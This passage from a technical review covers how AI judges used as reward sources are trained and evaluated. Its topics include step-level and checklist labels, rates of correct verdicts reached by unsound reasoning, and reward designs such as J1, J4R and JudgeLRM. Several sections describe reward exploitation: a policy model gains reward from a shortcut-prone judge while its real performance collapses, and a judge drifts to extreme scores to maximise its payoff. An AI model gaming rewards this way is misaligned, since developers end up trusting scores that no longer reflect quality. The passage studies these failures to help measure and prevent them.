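Developers can also break a long judgement into smaller ones and collect a label for each. In the 50-step example, a label on every step would show that the judge was wrong about step 31 and right about step 32. Training could then discourage only the passage on step 31. Developers must keep the rewards separate for this to work. If they average the 50 step scores into one reward for the whole rationale, the reward can take more values, but every token still gets the same advantage.

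*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), by contrast, provides preferences between complete attempts by tool-using agents and proposes them as training data for judges of long plans and tool logs. Each pair has only one label, so the credit-assignment problem remains.

#### Checklists

With a checklist, the judge gives a verdict on each requirement, so the new labels must record which requirements the work met. Someone also has to write the checklist. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends criteria that don't overlap, which reduces noise in the scores. It also scores the process separately from the outcome, because an agent may take all the right steps and still fail when a website blocks it. Each recording therefore needs two human labels. The resulting judge for web tasks agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other.

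Accurate answers on individual items don't guarantee an accurate overall verdict. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which compares ways of checking desktop tasks, a judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 of 120 complete tasks, or 79%. At 92.2% accuracy per item, a judge would get three independent items all right about 78% of the time. Programs that inspected the application's state agreed with people on 97.3% of items and 113 of the 120 tasks. The judge did worse partly because some of the evidence, such as earlier terminal output, was no longer on the screen.

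Errors on single items don't always add up in this way. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on personalised tasks, found that its judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria and 97.0% of whole tasks, in a sample of 100 attempts. This can happen because one clear failure decides the verdict. If an agent has booked the wrong hotel, it fails the task even if the judge and the annotators disagree about whether it chose the right room.

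Checking each requirement separately also takes more computation. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that gathers evidence for each requirement, makes tens of model and tool calls per recording, about ten times as many as a judge that decides in one call. It abstains when the recording contains no evidence either way. Developers who train on its verdicts have to decide what reward an abstention earns, a question that is easy to overlook when the judge must answer yes or no.

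#### Verdicts on single steps

Verdicts on each step show where an attempt went wrong. A judge of mathematics may similarly have to find the first wrong step in a proof. This requires far more labels than a single verdict on the whole attempt. To test computer-use judges, Wan and colleagues collected a human verdict on each of 278 recordings and another 5,634 labels on individual steps.

The team trained its own judge mostly on labels from stronger models. People scored about 20 recordings, which the team used to refine the instructions for a larger model. That model and another then produced judgements for recordings of 10,905 tasks, and the team trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. The resulting judge first summarises every step in text, then picks one screenshot at a time and generates a specific question about it, for up to eight rounds. This separates finding the evidence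 from reading it, so the judge doesn't have to read the decisive screenshot alongside irrelevant ones.

A judge can often be right about the outcome of an attempt without knowing where it went wrong. In a version built from larger models, removing the rounds of questions lowered F1 on whole recordings only from 74.9 to 72.6, but lowered F1 on wrong steps from 45.7 to 38.7. The trained judge's F1 was 74.2 on whole recordings, where a human expert scored 82.2, but only 38.0 on wrong steps. It found only a third of the wrong steps, and fewer than half of the steps it called wrong were wrong. The team chose recordings with unclear outcomes, so these scores probably understate how well the judge would do on ordinary ones.

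It is less clear how much step verdicts add when the judge's output becomes the reward for an agent. Wan and colleagues trained an agent to operate presentation software, using three versions of their judge's reward. The agent succeeded on 35.9% of test tasks with yes-or-no verdicts, 33.6% with graded scores and 38.8% with graded scores plus step scores. The standard deviation across repeated runs was about 2 points, so the difference between the first and last figures could be due to chance.

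*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for ALFWorld and for WebShop, a simulated online shop. In both, a model's verdicts on each step improved the training of agents, even on tasks that the same model rarely completed itself. The judging worked well when the model saw the whole attempt and was asked whether each action had helped achieve the goal. An action such as opening a drawer may look pointless until the agent needs what was inside, so judging short pieces of a recording separately would lose information. *OSWorld-Pro* also asks for a verdict on every step but, after extensive experiments with the design, gives the judge the entire attempt in a single request. Splitting the judgement into steps makes each question shorter, but the judge may still have to read the whole attempt.

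#### A new shortcut

Most steps in most work are sound, which gives a judge a new way to earn reward without checking anything. In the 50-step example, one step in a hundred is wrong across the set of solutions. The careful judge labels 97.9% of the steps correctly, while a judge that calls every step sound labels 99% correctly. If each correct step verdict earned the same reward, training would favour the judge that never finds an error. Giving the sound steps and the wrong steps equal total weight reverses the ranking, and the careful judge then scores 94% while the other scores 50%.

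Real data is nearly as lopsided. Only about 500 of the steps in Wan and colleagues' test are wrong, so they report F1 instead of accuracy. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests verdicts on instructions with several constraints, warns that a judge can have high overall correctness and still be weak at detecting the few constraints that a response violates. A developer who divides a verdict into parts therefore needs enough labels overall and enough labelled failures, which are rarer.

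#### Correcting only the steps that matter

Labelling every step may be wasteful if only a few decide the result. A possible alternative comes from research on training agents rather than judges. In *HINT-SD*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a model reread each of its failed attempts from beginning to end, pick at most three steps that had contributed to the failure, and write a correction for each. They then trained only the model's behaviour at those steps.

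On BFCL v3, a test of using tools over several turns, this raised the average score from 25.9% to 41.9%. GRPO with the final reward reached 31.6%, feedback applied to the whole attempt 30.8% and feedback on every turn 28.3%. The placement of feedback mattered at least as much as the amount. In a separate experiment, the team gave the model the same written correction at different points, and it improved success by 8.7 points when given just before the faulty step but by only 2.7 when given at the start.

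A judge could in principle reread its own rationale after a wrong verdict and look for the check that misled it. Finding that check would probably be harder than finding an agent's mistake. Yeo and colleagues found that the steps their model picked exactly matched those picked by a stronger model for 85% of the errors that had caused a visible failure, such as a rejected tool call, but for only 57% of errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation. A judge's rationale is almost entirely reasoning, and unless the judge uses tools, it gets no error message when a check goes wrong.

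## How often judges are right for the wrong reasons

The 26% spurious share in the coin-toss example came from assumed numbers. To measure the share for a real judge, researchers need a way to tell whether a rationale is sound. Most compare it with a *reference rationale*, a set of reasons written by a person or a stronger model. Their estimates range from under 2% to over 60%, depending on the judge, the data and the test.

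### What counts as spurious correctness

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge choosing the right response for the wrong reason. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A offers sympathy and a short bulleted list of ways to recover. Response B explains that such anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge prefers A, which matches the label, but its reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan, while the reason in the reference rationale is A's empathy.

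An unsound rationale may be false, as in the French Revolution example, or true but beside the point, as here. Lai and colleagues express spurious correctness as a rate:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with an unsound rationale / all correct verdicts

If a judge gets 75 of 100 verdicts right and 30 of those 75 have unsound rationales, then 40% of its correct verdicts are right for the wrong reasons. The other 45 have both a correct verdict and a sound rationale. Lai and colleagues call the share of all judgements that meet both conditions the fidelity score, which is 45% in this example.

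The rate excludes wrong verdicts, whatever their rationales. A judge can have a low rate and still be wrong often, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

A rationale can also be sound but incomplete. In the game advertisements example, o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, which were enough to support its verdict.

A rationale can also be sound without reporting what caused the verdict. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer out of habit and then finds two real errors in the shorter one. Its rationale would pass a comparison with a reference, although the verdict came from a shortcut. Conversely, the remark about the bulleted list may accurately report why the judge chose A. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls a mismatch between the rationale and the cause of the verdict rationalization bias, and treats it as a separate problem. Detecting it takes an experiment, such as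 lengthening one answer to see whether the verdict changes. Comparing a rationale with a reference can't detect it, so the measured rates may miss some reliance on shortcuts.

### Mathematics answers and pairwise verdicts

Wang and colleagues, who supplied the French Revolution example, compared two tasks. For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answer and the working in each model's solution against a reference solution. Cases where one was right and the other wrong were extremely rare for every model.

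The other task used pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human reviewers chose between two responses and explained why. A program checked each verdict against the label, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judge's critique with the human one. Critiques were flawed for 26.10% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, an open judge trained with outcome rewards.

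These figures allow a rough estimate of g, the chance that unsound reasoning reaches the right verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 82.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so about 21.4% of all its judgements were correct with a flawed critique (0.821 × 0.261), and 17.9% were wrong. Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always had flawed critiques. If they always did, flawed critiques led to the right verdict 54% of the time (21.4/39.3). The same calculation gives 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 45% for RM-R1. Random guessing would produce similar rates, but so could a mixture of helpful and misleading cues.

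The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because the two tasks had different tests. A mathematical solution passed if its working was valid, whereas a critique had to make much the same main points as a human reviewer. The test extracts the core points from both critiques and computes an F1 score for how well they match. Suppose the human gives one core reason, and the judge gives that reason and three others. The judge has included the human's only reason, but just a quarter of its own reasons match, so F1 is 0.4. When Wang and colleagues used this test in training, a critique needed more than 0.5 to pass, so this one would fail even if all four reasons were valid. The stricter test probably explains some of the gap between the tasks, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between almost none and more than a quarter.

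Wang and colleagues checked the test on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro extracting the core points, the test agreed with 45 of the labels, or 91.8%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 81% to 97%. If the test misclassifies about 8% of correct verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 34%, depending on the direction of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also grading its own critiques, which may have helped its score.

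A simpler method is to ask a model whether a critique is correct without showing it a human critique. On the same 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 36 of the labels when asked this way, GPT-5 mini with 24 and GPT-4o mini with 13, which is worse than chance. Leniency may partly explain the low agreement. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three model judges read explanations of why a request had been denied and rated whether the stated reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings barely distinguished explanations that would have helped the requester win approval from those that would not (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance).

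### Matching reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, used a finer measure called *rationale consistency*. The team sampled HelpSteer3 pairs from general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks, then used GPT-5 to split the human reviewers' comments into separate points, each tied to specific evidence. The final set had 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each.

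Each judge listed its five main reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. A Qwen model then matched each human point with at most one of the judge's reasons and scored the match between 0 and 1. Each of the judge's reasons could also match only one human point, so a single broad remark could not earn credit for several. For one pair,

rationale consistency = sum of the match scores / number of human points

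and a judge's overall score is the average over all pairs.

Among the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but much less consistent. The best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a model's correct verdicts are spurious. A judge that finds one decisive error but misses three other points on the human list scores 0.25, even if that error alone justifies the verdict. The average also includes wrong verdicts. When the human list has seven points, a judge limited to five reasons can't score above 5/7, or 0.71. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only points about problems, so a judge that prefers an answer for a real strength may get no credit for saying so.

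In one pair, a valid reason was left off the reference list. The user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One human reviewer noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as extraneous when compiling the list. When GPT-5 later judged this pair, it mentioned Douglas Hurd and got no credit. It still scored 100%, because it also gave the three listed reasons and extra reasons don't affect this measure. The extra reason would have lowered its F1 score.

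The Qwen team calls the pattern in o3-mini "deceptive alignment", meaning only that a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety the phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well during training while hiding different aims, but the experiment doesn't test for hidden aims.

The scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of the Qwen model (R² = 0.983). Models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs that other people had annotated, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But agreement between evaluators doesn't prove that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that three model judges agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but did not reproduce the human assessments. Matching two short lists is easier than assessing legal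 reasoning, so errors in the matching are probably a smaller worry than gaps in the human lists. In the legal study too, the quality of a model's reasoning was almost no guide to whether its prediction matched the court's decision.

### Rates on three benchmarks

Lai and colleagues measured spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, another set of preference pairs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference rationales. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of three human reviewers. For the other two benchmarks, it was given only the label and wrote a justification for it.

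Gemini 3 Pro then acted as the *meta-judge*, a model that evaluates a judge's rationale. It picked out the decisive factors in the reference and checked whether the judge had explicitly named them. Vague remarks, such as saying that one answer was more detailed, did not count. The table gives results for nine of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
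|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2% | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
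| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than seven points in this table, while the spurious share varies about tenfold. Stronger models generally do better. Lai and colleagues also report that models have a lower spurious share when they reason at length before answering. That is true of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher share than the ordinary one on all three benchmarks.

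The measured rate of being right for the wrong reasons can depend heavily on the test. On pairs from HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 12.4% in Lai and colleagues' study and 26.1% in Wang and colleagues' study. Lai and colleagues' meta-judge checks for the decisive factors and doesn't penalise extra points, which probably explains part of the difference. A single rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test, and a large gap between two judges on the same test is more informative.

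### Two judges with the same accuracy

RRM-32B, a judge trained with outcome rewards, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, scored 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE-Preference. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, but their spurious rates differ by 17 to 26 points.

Lai and colleagues used two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train separate copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the copy's response with one that another model had written in advance. The copy got +1 if its response won without being much longer than the other one, and −1 otherwise. Reward rose steadily in both runs. But on tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and general conversation, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the copy trained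 with RRM-32B collapsed.

Shortcuts are a plausible explanation. On a fixed benchmark, a cue such as a bulleted list may appear in better answers often enough that a judge that relies on it has good accuracy. A policy model trained against that judge changes its answers to get more reward. If the policy learns to put a bulleted list in every response, the list no longer distinguishes good answers from bad, but the judge still rewards it.

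The results give some indirect support to this explanation. Assuming every wrong verdict came with an unsound rationale, RRM-32B reached the right verdict in 64% of the cases where its rationale was unsound, compared with 53% for Qwen3-14B. A judge that relied on useful cues would be right in such cases more often than one that guessed. But RRM-32B's figure would also be higher if the meta-judge had rejected more of its valid reasons.

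Comparing two judges can't settle the question, especially when they differ in size and training as well as in their rationales. Lai and colleagues therefore looked at a larger group, including four judges they had trained themselves. On HelpSteer3, a judge's fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the policy models trained with that judge, while accuracy had a correlation of only 0.366.

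This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation calculated from the other six judges' published scores is 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity also has the higher correlation on the other two benchmarks, by about 0.15 on RewardBench 2 and 0.27 on PPE-Preference. These differences are only suggestive, because there are only six judges and four of them are trained versions of the other two. The RRM-32B result still shows that a judge with ordinary benchmark accuracy can be a poor source of rewards.

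### How far to trust a reference rationale

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to using reference rationales as the standard. A rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, and rejecting it raises the measured rate of spurious correctness. A rationale can also resemble the reference while relying on unsupported claims, and accepting it lowers the measured rate.

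Lai and colleagues accept that there may be several valid reasons to prefer one answer over another, but they think this is more of a theoretical problem than a practical one. They point out that the meta-judge rejects the reasons behind few of strong models' correct verdicts, which suggests that these models converge on the same reasons. On HelpSteer3, the meta-judge rejected the reasons behind 11.7% of the correct verdicts from GPT-5's thinking version, so it can't have rejected valid alternatives more often than that. This limit doesn't apply to weaker judges. A judge that gives one good reason in two sentences is more likely to miss the reference's decisive factor than one that discusses ten differences between the answers.

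Gemini 3 Pro's rates need more caution because the model wrote the references, graded the rationales and was also one of the judges under test. A model that compares the same two answers twice will tend to pick out the same points both times. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate on every benchmark, and on PPE-Preference, where it had written the references from the labels alone, its 1.6% was far below the next-best 6.9%. Its overlapping roles could have lowered its own rates without changing the order of the other judges much. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family, did slightly worse than GPT-5's thinking version.

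A reference written from a label may also be a rationalisation if the label is wrong or the answers are equally good. The instructions required Gemini 3 Pro to conclude that the labelled response was better. If it found no important difference, it had to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. A judge that mentioned only formatting could pass against such a reference.

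Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's grading of 53 correct verdicts from Qwen3-14B with people's grading and found good agreement, with an F1 of 0.90. But the people used the same reference rationales, so they checked how well Gemini matched rationales to the references, not whether the references were right. The sample also covered only one judge, and an automated test that works better on some judges' writing than on others' can produce false differences between judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a language-inference model tried to work out each judge's verdict from its rationale. It agreed with human annotators on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales but on only 54% of Qwen3-32B's, in samples of 24 to 39 per judge.

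Sun and colleagues would instead ask whether a rationale's evidence and inferences are valid, whether it covers the important issues, and whether the verdict follows from what it establishes. This avoids penalising a judge for reaching the same verdict by a different argument. But a model still has to list the important issues in advance, so a valid reason missing from that list may get too little credit.

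### Planting the error in advance

Another way to reduce the problem is to create pairs with a known difference. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with questions with known answers, in fields including medicine, law, science and school mathematics. For each correct answer, GPT-4o wrote a short explanation and a flawed counterpart that contained an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. The researchers could then check whether a judge had found the planted error.

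One study tested seven judges and examined the rationales for their correct verdicts only. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't one of the seven, checked whether each rationale identified the relevant error or criterion rather than just restating the verdict. On 245 difficult pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales passed 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's passed 44.4%.

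The failure rates, 16.7% and 55.6%, closely approximate rates of spurious correctness, although they also include rationales that were merely empty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16.7% falls between the 12.4% and 26.1% from the two HelpSteer3 tests. The pairs were selected for difficulty, so the rates on ordinary pairs may well be lower.

All seven judges in this test date from 2024 or 2025, as do the judges in the HelpSteer3 studies. If more capable judges still tend to have lower spurious rates, the best models of 2026 should do better. But developers often train small judges to supply rewards, because a training run needs so many verdicts. The existing judges with 4 to 32 billion parameters in Lai and colleagues' study had spurious rates of 33% to 59% on HelpSteer3, and improvements in the largest models don't by themselves lower those rates.

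## Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone

RM-R1 and RRM-32B, two of the judges with high spurious rates, learned from outcome rewards. That kind of training also makes judges noticeably more accurate, and *J1* is a clear example. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They built pairs with known labels from 17,000 real user requests and 5,000 mathematics problems. Each pair went into the training set twice, with the responses in opposite orders.
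2. For every input, the judge sampled five rollouts.
3. A program read each verdict from between two tags and assigned the outcome reward.
4. GRPO updated the judge, which then wrote fresh judgements on the next batch.

With five rollouts, an easy pair often provides no training signal because every verdict is right. A judge that is right 90% of the time on a pair gets all five verdicts right 59% of the time. With 16 rollouts, it would get every verdict right only 19% of the time.

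A judge may also learn less from the pairs than their number suggests. The worse response to a user request answers a distorted version of that request, so a judge can probably get many of these pairs right by noticing which response strays from the request, without checking any facts.

### J1's gains in accuracy

Even so, the training also improved verdicts on responses from other sources. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after training. For the last two tests, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders.

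| Test | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (people's choices between chatbots) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness (questions with checkable answers) | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and differences in style) | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench (hard reasoning pairs) | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
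| FollowBenchEval (requests with several constraints) | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 |

The 70B judge improved by 7.2 points on questions with checkable answers but by only 0.4 on matching people's choices. This may be because people often choose between two acceptable answers, whereas each training pair contains one that is deliberately worse. The RewardBench scores may be slightly too high, because the team used that benchmark to decide which version of the model to keep.

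An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two finished outputs more likely relative to the worse one. On the two PPE tests combined, J1 beat EvalPlanner by 5.7 points at 8B parameters and by 1.7 at 70B. On RewardBench, the 70B EvalPlanner scored half a point higher than J1.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts, which changed the 8B judge's score by +2.9 points on JudgeBench, −2.6 on RM-Bench and −6.3 on FollowBenchEval. They conclude that it makes the judge slightly worse. But under GRPO's original scaling, rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Unless unreadable outputs received some third value, the two runs differed only by chance, and the gaps between them indicate how much scores vary from run to run. Adding a reward for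 correct formatting and changing the prompt had effects about as small, so those comparisons don't show that one design is better than another.

### Keeping the verdict when the answers swap places

Whitehouse and colleagues tried three ways to reduce position bias. The first was to train on both orders of every pair instead of one order chosen at random. This raised the share of pairs that the 8B judge got right in both orders from 36.6% to 42.0% on JudgeBench, but only from 38.3% to 39.1% on the much larger PPE Correctness.

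The second was a consistency reward, given only when the judge was right in both orders. On PPE Correctness, it raised the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, and lowered the share on which the verdict flipped from 36.8% to 28.7%. The judge became more consistent but no better at telling good responses from bad ones, as its accuracy went from 59.2% to 58.4% in one order and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other. The scores in the table above come from the version without this reward.

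The third was to judge pointwise. The 8B pointwise judge got 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs right and gave equal scores on another 9.4%. If a tie counts as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.8% over the two orders. The pointwise judge's advantage is again consistency. On JudgeBench, even the untrained 8B Llama scored 46.3% when it judged pointwise, slightly more than the best trained pairwise 8B judge (45.4%). Averaging 32 scores per response removed most of the ties and brought the 70B pointwise judge to 74.8% on PPE Correctness, against 73.7% for the pairwise judge with 32 votes.

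Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *J4R*, treat position bias as a sign of guessing. They compared 11 judges and found that verdicts flipped far more often on hard reasoning pairs than on ordinary ones. They also noted that the usual remedy is weak if the two orders of a pair form separate GRPO groups, because nothing connects them. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in every rollout of one group and wrong in every rollout of the other, so neither group provides a signal.

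Their method, equivalent-initial-state GRPO, samples 16 rollouts in each order and adds two advantages together. The local one compares a rollout with the others in the same order, and the global one compares it with all 32:

advantage = (R − mean of its order) / SD of its order + (R − mean of all 32) / SD of all 32

For the judge that always picks the first answer, the local part is zero but the global part is +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so the bias is now penalised. The next table shows a milder case, in which the judge is right 12 times out of 16 when the better answer comes first and 4 times when it comes second.

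| Better answer | Verdict | Rollouts | Local | Global | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | 12 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| First | Wrong | 4 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| Second | Right | 4 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 2.73 |
| Second | Wrong | 12 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

A correct verdict that goes against the bias gets 2.73, and one that follows it gets 1.58. The global part alone would give both the same credit. When Xu and colleagues trained a judge with only the global part, it did no better on JudgeBench than the model they started from.

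The full method did help. Starting from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and using 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics and logic questions, they compared it with ordinary GRPO on both orders:

| Training | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, same choice in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% |
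| Ordinary GRPO, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% |
| Equivalent-initial-state GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% |

ReasoningJudgeBench is the team's own set of 1,483 pairs.

We can also calculate the judge's average accuracy in a single order from these figures, since a verdict that flips is right exactly once. This average rose only from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench, so most of the improvement came from verdicts that stopped flipping. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders grew from 19.7% to 24.3%. This could matter if the judge supplies rewards, because a policy model can learn to exploit a consistent error much more easily than a random one.

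### Rewarding scores as well as the choice

A verdict can also include scores, which give the reward more to compare. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, had their judge score both answers from 1 to 10 and compared the scores with GPT-4's. The reward has three parts besides a point for correct formatting:

- *relation*: 2 if the scores put the answers in the right order (or correctly tie them), otherwise −1.5
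- *absolute*: 1 if both scores match exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2
- *confidence*: 0.2 if the order is right and the gap is at least as wide as GPT-4's

Suppose GPT-4 gave the answers 8 and 5.

| Judge's scores | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 and 6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
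| 10 and 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 and 8 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

A guess now rarely earns the full reward, but the reward still ignores the rationale.

On PandaLM, a test with human labels, F1 rose from 59.8 for the original 7B model to 75.1 after training. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored 72.5, although the two agreed with people about equally often (78.3% and 78.7%). Without the absolute and confidence parts of the reward, the trained judge's F1 was 70.4. When Chen and colleagues leave out the tied pairs, about a tenth of the test, the difference made by these two parts shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.1 (83.5 with them and 82.4 without). The two parts seem to help the judge recognise ties more than they help it find the better answer.

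The gains also may not extend to harder material. Xu and colleagues ran the 7B judge on JudgeBench, where it was right in both orders on 33.7% of pairs, compared with 38.9% for the model it started from. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the figures were 11.9% and 30.2%. They note that its outputs often had the wrong format, which may explain part of the deficit.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, tried a reward with no target scores. Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and it gained the gap between the two scores if its choice was right and lost the gap if it was wrong. It soon gave almost nothing but extreme scores. This follows from the arithmetic. If the judge is right with probability p, a gap of d earns on average

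pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d

so whenever p is above one half, the widest possible gap pays best, even if the judge is barely confident. Accuracy on RewardBench was also about 3 points lower than without this reward. Huang and colleagues think the cure is data with absolute scores, which *JudgeLRM* has. They settled for a rating from 1 to 3 of how much better the preferred answer is. It helped their 32B judge slightly and made an 8B judge worse.

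### Learning from finished judgements or fresh ones

*Think-J* mainly compares offline learning, from a prepared set of judgements, with online learning, from judgements the model writes as it trains. Both versions start with 707 rationales from DeepSeek-R1, so the method isn't purely reinforcement learning.

For the offline version, Huang and colleagues trained a second model, the critic, to write a rationale for a given verdict. When the judge is right, the critic writes a rationale for the wrong verdict, and this rationale becomes the bad example. When the judge is wrong, the critic writes a rationale for the right verdict, and this becomes the good example. They then trained the judge to favour the good examples, using DPO combined with supervised training on those examples.

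Here a rationale counts as good whenever its verdict matches the label, even if the judge reached that verdict by counting bullet points. The critic's rationales carry a further risk, because a model that must defend a given verdict may produce a plausible argument that it would never have used to reach a verdict.

The online version uses GRPO with the outcome reward, a penalty for bad formatting and, for some models, the rating of how much better one answer is than the other. On RewardBench, an 8B Llama model rose from 68.8% to 83.2% with the offline version and 84.1% with the online one. A 7B Qwen model rose from 77.4% to 83.3% offline and 85.3% online. These leads of one or two points are weak evidence that online learning is better, especially as some rows in the paper's tables are identical under different labels. GRPO without the 707 starting rationales still raised the Llama model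 to 80.8%, so outcome rewards can account for most of the improvement.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can only compare answers, which makes it hard to use directly as a reward. This applies less to *J1*'s pointwise judge. But none of the four papers trains a policy model with its judge, and the results for RRM-32B showed that accuracy on fixed pairs does not reliably predict how that training would turn out.

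### Whether useful habits emerge

None of these papers measures how often the reasons behind correct verdicts are sound. Instead, they give examples of good habits. Whitehouse and colleagues report that *J1* learns to write down criteria, produce its own reference answer, recheck whether a response is correct and compare the two responses. They illustrate each habit with an excerpt but don't count how often it appears before and after training. The prompt asks for criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer, but not for rechecking. The three habits it asks for may therefore owe as much to the prompt as to the reward.

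*JudgeLRM* has the same limitation. In its main example, the judge compares two sets of study notes on American history, points out that one wrongly dates the country's founding to 1775, and scores them 2 and 9. Chen and colleagues give passages of this rationale labels such as verification, double checking and error identification. The rationale is good and the error is real, but one annotated case can't show how common such checks are or whether training made them more common.

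There is better evidence that some of these habits could help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave untrained Qwen3 judges a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the reasoning mode switched off, the 4B model's accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat pairs rose from 60.1% to 70.3%. The smallest model, at 0.6B, fell from 64.0% to 57.1% on ordinary chat. A small judge's own reference answers will often be worse than Claude's, so someone would have to check whether they were right as well as count them.

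### Longer rationales and better verdicts

Rationales often get longer during this training. In *J4R*, the main judge's rationales grew by nearly 50% while its accuracy and consistency rose fairly steadily. *JudgeLRM*'s rationales also grew, as did those of *Think-J* under GRPO, where Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra detail improved accuracy. But the longer rationales may not have caused the gains. *J4R*'s formula also averages over the tokens of each rollout, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues favours longer outputs among the wrong ones.

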